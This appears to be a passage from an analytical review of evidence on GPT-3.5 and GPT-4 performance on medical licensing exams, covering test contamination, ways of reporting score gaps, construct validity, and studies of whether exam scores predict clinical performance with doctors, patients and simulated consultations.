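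Another uncertainty is that web browsing was on in both British rounds. Baskaran and colleagues argue that GPT-4 should have been able to score 100% because the official answers were online, and they suggest invented facts and human-like biases to explain why it didn't. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 didn't search the web for every question. A record of which replies involved a search would have settled the matter.

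Readers can check for such problems only if they know when a test was run. The study of 109 Step 2 questions gives no test dates. Hsieh, Wang and colleagues used the API, where they could have chosen a dated model, but their methods section lists only "GPT-3.5-turbo" and "GPT-4", with no date. "GPT-4" could mean any of several models.

### Questions the models may have seen

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions or their answers. The model might then reproduce answers it could not have worked out. This would inflate the gap between the versions only if GPT-4 benefited more than GPT-3.5, which is plausible because a more capable model may retain more of its training data.

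Researchers usually try to avoid testing a model on questions it saw in training by choosing ones published after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Flores-Cohaila and colleagues did this with Peru's 2022 exam. The researchers who used the 109 Step 2 questions relied on the same reasoning, since those questions came out in June 2022.

A model is much less likely to have been trained on the exact questions if they were released after its training cutoff, but it's still possible. Examiners reuse and adapt old questions, so a set released in 2022 may contain some that had circulated for years. Each cutoff also applies only to a particular model, and OpenAI kept updating ChatGPT without disclosing what text it used. If browsing is on, the chatbot can also find text published after the cutoff.

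Other checks are weaker. Funk and colleagues looked up a random selection of their questions in major search engines and found none of the answers, but a search in 2023 can't show what OpenAI had collected earlier. The Step 2 study also compared ChatGPT-4's diagnoses for 54 case reports published before 2021 with those for nine published later, and found no significant difference. One diagnosis among the nine later cases changes that group's score by 11 points, so the comparison could have missed a large effect.

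Nananukul and Kejriwal gave a more direct test to the twelve newer models they had also tested with and without answer options. They showed each model only the four options and asked it to write the question. A language model then judged whether the written question tested the same thing as the original. The strongest model succeeded on 27% of the 2,576 questions and the weakest on 9%.

A success doesn't prove that the model remembered the question. Even a doctor who had never seen the thyroid question could guess from its five options alone that it describes a patient with palpitations and asks for the diagnosis.

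Nananukul and Kejriwal checked for this by having another model, Claude Opus 5.5, review 120 of the successful reconstructions twice. Both times it classified 107 as inferable from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and it found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. This check is weaker than it seems because the researchers had instructed the models to write a short question without inventing details about the patient. In a separate test, they gave the models the first half of 180 questions and asked for the second half. Naming a question's dataset didn't help, and nearly word-for-word completions were rare.

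The models did better on questions they could reconstruct, by 7 points with answer options and 14 without. Memory may not explain this difference, because easy questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct. On the same question, models that could reconstruct it were no more likely to answer it correctly than models that could not.

The questions that a model could not reconstruct give the most useful figures for the gap between a stronger and a weaker model. With options, the larger models lead by an average of 10.1 points, both on all the questions and on those that each model could not reconstruct. Without options, their average lead is 13.4 points on all the questions and only slightly smaller, at 12.7 points, on those that each model could not reconstruct.

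This suggests that familiar questions do not explain much of the lead, at least for these models. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model may give a memorised answer without being able to write the question from its options. The team also did not test GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, whose training data were different, so any effect of contamination on the original comparisons remains unknown.

### Points, odds and errors

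Researchers who agree on the scores can still make the gap look larger or smaller by how they describe it. On licensing exams, GPT-4 averaged 81% and GPT-3.5 averaged 58%, which they could report as a 23-point lead for GPT-4 or as 2.2 times as many errors for GPT-3.5.

GPT-3.5 gave 1.4 right answers for each wrong one (58/42) and GPT-4 gave 4.3 (81/19), so the odds ratio is 3.1. This is larger than the ratio of their right answers, which is 1.4 (81/58).

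The measures can disagree about which of two gaps is larger:

| Exam | ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 (%) | Version gap (points) | Odds ratio | Errors by ChatGPT-3.5 for each error by ChatGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing exams, pooled averages | 58, 81 | 23 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Japanese ophthalmology boards | 22.4, 45.8 | 23.4 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Peruvian licensing exam | 77.2, 86.1 | 8.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| USMLE Step 2 practice, 109 questions | 47.7, 87.2 | 39.4 | 7.4 | 4.1 |

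The gap is much larger on the ophthalmology boards than in Peru, in both points and odds, but ChatGPT-4 cut errors by a larger proportion in Peru. The ratio of errors is more informative than the gap in points for someone who has to catch the mistakes.

Comparing odds also allows for GPT-3.5's high starting score in Peru. With an odds ratio of 3.1, the average for licensing exams, GPT-4 would have scored 91% there, a lead of 14 points. Its actual lead was 9 points, so the high starting score explains only part of why the lead in Peru was smaller than average.

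Papers that report an odds ratio should also state how it was calculated. In the Peru data, the two models' total scores give an odds ratio of 1.8. A paired analysis of the same answers usually divides the 25 questions that only GPT-4 got right by the nine that only GPT-3.5 got right, which gives 2.8.

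## What exam accuracy says about clinical ability

ChatGPT-4 scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on medical exams, and many readers conclude that it is better at medicine. That conclusion rests on three assumptions:

1. Exams cover the knowledge that doctors need.
2. A higher score means more of that knowledge in a model, as it does in a person.
3. A model with more of that knowledge is more useful in the care of patients.

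Psychologists have a similar problem with intelligence and depression, which they can only measure indirectly. They say that a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 papers on tests for language models, warns that a high score on a test without construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to medical exams. It describes the modern view that a test is valid only for a particular conclusion. An exam can therefore be a good basis for licensing graduates but a poor one for choosing a chatbot.

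### What a pass means for a person

A licensing exam checks whether a candidate has the basic knowledge to practise medicine. Exam boards have refined it over decades based on how people perform, but they never rely on it alone. Candidates have also spent years in medical school, partly on hospital wards, and new doctors work under supervision. Many medical students also take practical exams in which they question and advise people playing patients. *Clinical Performance and Communication Skills of ChatGPT Versus Physicians in Emergency Medicine* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) says educators developed these practical exams because traditional exams cannot fully assess clinical skills.

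Other people have usually already seen a graduate who scores 81% take a history, examine a patient and ask for help when unsure, but nobody has checked whether GPT-4, with the same score, can do these things.

Exam scores are an imperfect guide to clinical ability even for people. *AgentClinic* (2024), which presents a simulated clinic for testing models, cites a study in which USMLE scores predicted medical residents' performance poorly. However, residents have normally passed most of the exam already, so such a study can't show how people who failed would have performed.

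### What exams leave out

Alaa and colleagues compared MedQA, the public set of American licensing questions, with doctors' notes from a large academic hospital. MedQA covered a range of clinical situations but had too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. This probably makes models look more capable than they are. When GPT-4 answered the British practice questions without answer options, it had much less trouble naming a disease than choosing a treatment.

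The hospital notes also contained far more medical concepts than the exam questions did, many of them irrelevant to the decision. The exam question about the woman with Graves' disease describes almost nothing except her weight loss, pulse and protruding eyes. In a clinic, she might complain mainly of poor sleep and trouble at work, and the doctor would have to ask about her appetite and notice her eyes.

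Open-ended exams are closer to practice than multiple-choice ones because the model has to produce the answer instead of picking it from a list. But most of them still supply the relevant facts, in a doctor's words.

### The evidence for better medical knowledge

GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 still appears to be real. It scored higher on general and specialist exams from several continents and in several languages, and on written cases as well as multiple-choice questions. A single exam might have leaked answers or options that are easy to guess, but the flaws of so many different tests are unlikely to all favour the same model. Better reading of the questions may explain part of the lead, though that would also help in clinical practice. Skill at guessing explains little of it, judging by the questions about an invented organ.

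Clinical work requires medical knowledge. If a model does not associate protruding eyes with Graves' disease, detecting them will not help it diagnose the condition. A low exam score is therefore stronger evidence that a model is unfit for clinical work than a high score is evidence that it is fit.

### Doctors working with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 test of whether GPT-4's knowledge helps doctors. Fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. A random half could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus alongside their usual sources, such as Google and medical reference sites. The others had only their usual sources.

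For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. The graders did not know who had used GPT-4.

| | Median score (%) | Estimated difference from doctors without GPT-4 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without GPT-4 | 74 | |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 76 | 2 (95% confidence interval −4 to 8) |
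| GPT-4 alone | 92 | 16 (2 to 30) |

GPT-4 alone did much better than the doctors, but having it available helped them little, if at all. Its result is good evidence of knowledge because the cases had never been public, so they could not have been in its training data. The result is imprecise, though, because it comes from only three runs of six cases.

The researchers had refined their prompt before giving GPT-4 the cases, while the doctors used it however they liked. Twenty-nine of the 50 doctors had never used such a chatbot or used one less than once a month. Goh and colleagues suggest that training in writing prompts might help. Some doctors may also have trusted their own judgment over a correct suggestion.

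A larger trial with a newer model had a better result. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) introduced a test based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, and in 2026 they added a trial with 101 doctors. Each doctor wrote plans for six cases, some with GPT-5.4 and some without AI. Access to AI significantly improved the plans, but many doctors made little use of it. They often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given. If they had adopted all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than the ones they wrote and higher than GPT-5.4.

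### Members of the public using a chatbot

Doctors can recognise a good suggestion, but members of the public may not. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant received one or two of ten everyday medical scenarios and had to name conditions that might be relevant and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

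When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those using the models. The models alone chose the right next step in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as people without a chatbot.

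In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of the conversations. When they missed, it was often because people had not described all their symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description. People also left many of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models named an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them relevant, and people were not much better than chance at picking the right ones.

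The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The drop from 94.9% to under 34.5% may exaggerate the effect of adding people. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition. This favours long lists, and people named only 1.3 conditions on average. The comparison with people who had no chatbot is fairer because both groups answered the same questions under the same rules. But it used models from 2024, which did not include GPT-3.5 or the original GPT-4.

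### Models that have to ask the questions

A chatbot could avoid some of these failures by asking better questions. Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *MedRoundsQA*, tested this skill on 1,387 diagnostic cases from exam question sets and a medical journal. They turned each case into a structured record with up to 24 kinds of information, such as symptoms and family history. In one test, a model received the whole record and named the disease. In the other, it received only a short extract and had up to 20 turns to question a simulated patient, played by another model with access to the record.

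All fifteen models scored 13 to 39 points lower in the consultation. GPT-4o fell from 67% to 32%, and the best model, Kimi-K2.5, fell from 72% to 42%. Removing the answer options from the original questions lowered scores by 10 to 26 points. For many models, moving from a written case to a consultation lowered scores at least as much as moving from multiple-choice to open-ended questions.

The models' questions were nearly always relevant, but they uncovered only 10% to 37% of the available information. Continuing a consultation beyond 6 to 12 turns barely helped. Of 943 failed consultations with three of the models, 40% ended with a hedge or a general suggestion for more tests instead of a diagnosis, and in 30% the model never asked the most important questions. Accuracy also depended on how the simulated patients talked. It was 7 to 8 points lower for patients with the least education than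 for those with the most, although their illnesses were the same.

Some of the hedging may be sensible. A doctor who suspects two diseases can examine the patient and order a test before deciding, but this evaluation required one diagnosis at the end of the conversation.

Mohamed and colleagues also had three resident physicians question the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The physicians diagnosed 48% correctly and five models averaged 27%. The weakest physician made 27 correct diagnoses, and the best model made 19. The physicians also needed fewer turns, 7 on average compared with 12 for the models.

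The choice of cases may have favoured the physicians. The team rated each case's difficulty by how long language models reasoned about it and how consistent and confident their answers were. If the team used these ratings to pick the 60 cases, it chose ones that models find hard. But physicians who rated difficulty independently agreed with 89% of the labels, so the cases were probably hard for people too.

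In the autumn of 2023, Park and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4 with 12 doctors at a South Korean hospital on 32 written emergency cases without answer options. ChatGPT-4's diagnoses averaged 5.4 out of 6 for accuracy, and the doctors' averaged 4.1. ChatGPT-4 led by even more in choosing tests and treatments.

In text conversations with volunteers playing patients, ChatGPT-4 scored 3.75 out of 5 for clinical accuracy and the doctors scored 3.33, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team calculated that, with 12 consultations on each side, the experiment had only a 22% chance of detecting a difference of this size. It therefore can't show whether ChatGPT-4's advantage disappeared in conversation or became harder to detect.

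ChatGPT-4 scored clearly higher than the doctors in Korea on history-taking, 3.9 to 2.7, which seems to conflict with the models' poor questioning in MedRoundsQA. But Park and colleagues used four fairly typical emergencies and had a single professor rate how thorough the questions were, whereas MedRoundsQA counted only the final diagnosis in its comparison with physicians. The doctors also had to type their questions, which may have made them briefer than usual.

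### Whether exam scores predict clinical performance

Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, reviewed 39 medical tests for language models. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on knowledge tests and 45% to 69% on practice-based tests, and they conclude that exam scores are misleading evidence of clinical readiness. The two ranges alone can't support that conclusion, because the practice-based tests may simply be harder and some, such as HealthBench, use a different scale.

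A better approach is to check whether the models that do better on exams also do better on clinical tasks. A correlation of 1 would mean that exam scores predict clinical scores perfectly, and 0 that they are no help. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), a paper on the quality of medical tests, reports such a correlation, as do Wu and colleagues. For the other two studies in this table, the correlation comes from their published scores for each model:

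| Study | Models | Exam-style score | Clinical measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaa and colleagues | 7 | MedQA | Decisions in matched hospital cases | −0.06 |
| Wu and colleagues | Up to 31 | MedQA | Avoiding doubtful recommendations | 0.51 |
| Wu and colleagues | Up to 31 | MedQA | Avoiding harm; giving a complete plan | Not significant |
| *Beyond the Leaderboard* | 3 | MedQA | Challenging cases from a medical journal | 0.95 |
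| Mohamed and colleagues | 15 | Written cases without options | Diagnosis in a simulated consultation | 0.77 |

The correlation of 0.95 is the least informative. It is based on only three models, and with so few, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about one time in five. It also relies on journal cases, which are more like exam questions than clinical practice.

Alaa and colleagues matched each MedQA question to ten hospital cases that involved the same drug or diagnosis. Their figures show essentially no correlation between MedQA scores and scores on the hospital cases, although they describe the correlation as modest. GPT-4 scored 71% on MedQA and only 28% on the hospital cases, partly because it often gave no answer. Without GPT-4, the correlation is still only 0.18.

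The same figures are more encouraging about individual questions. When the model PMY MedLlama had answered an exam question correctly, it was right on 45% of the matching hospital cases. Its overall accuracy on those cases was 36%, and it answered 75% of the exam questions correctly, so its accuracy after a wrong exam answer must have been about

(0.36 − 0.75 × 0.45)/0.25 = 0.09

or 9%. Three other models were also at least twice as accurate on cases that matched a question they had answered correctly. Alaa and colleagues saw little predictive value because they compared the 45% with the overall 36%, an average that already includes those cases. Some diseases may simply be easy in both settings, but for most of these models, a right exam answer did make a right clinical decision more likely. GPT-4 was the exception, at 29% and 26%.

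Wu and colleagues tested models using 100 consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. Specialists rated thousands of possible recommendations for benefit and harm. How well models avoided harm correlated with their scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, at 0.61, but MedQA scores did not significantly predict it. One likely reason is that recent models all score so high on MedQA that their scores barely differ.

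About 77% of the models' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. A multiple-choice exam rarely reveals this weakness, because the right action is always on the list.

Some clinical tasks need little medical knowledge, so exam scores should not be expected to predict performance on them. *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering* (2025) reports that, among smaller models, multiple-choice scores had a weak positive correlation with the quality of clinical notes and a negative correlation with summarising, where the source text already contains the information. Diagnosis does need medical knowledge, but *AgentClinic* reports that MedQA accuracy only weakly predicted diagnostic accuracy in its simulated clinic. Bean and colleagues also tested their three models on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The scores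 were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it had a success rate below 20%.

The correlation of 0.77 in MedRoundsQA is the best evidence that better written answers go with better consultations. Both tests used the same cases, so the correlation is probably higher than it would be with unrelated cases. On average, a model that led by 10 points on the written cases led by about 5 in the consultations.

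Written scores track consultation performance more closely when the models' scores are far apart. Among the nine models that scored between 60% and 72% on the written cases, the correlation between written and consultation scores was only 0.24. But in all 24 pairs of models whose written scores differed by at least 20 points, the model with the higher written score also did better in the consultations. Most of those pairs include one of the two weakest models, so the pairs are not independent evidence. GPT-4's average lead over GPT-3.5 on licensing exams is about 20 points, although its lead was smaller when the models diagnosed Japanese case reports without answer options.
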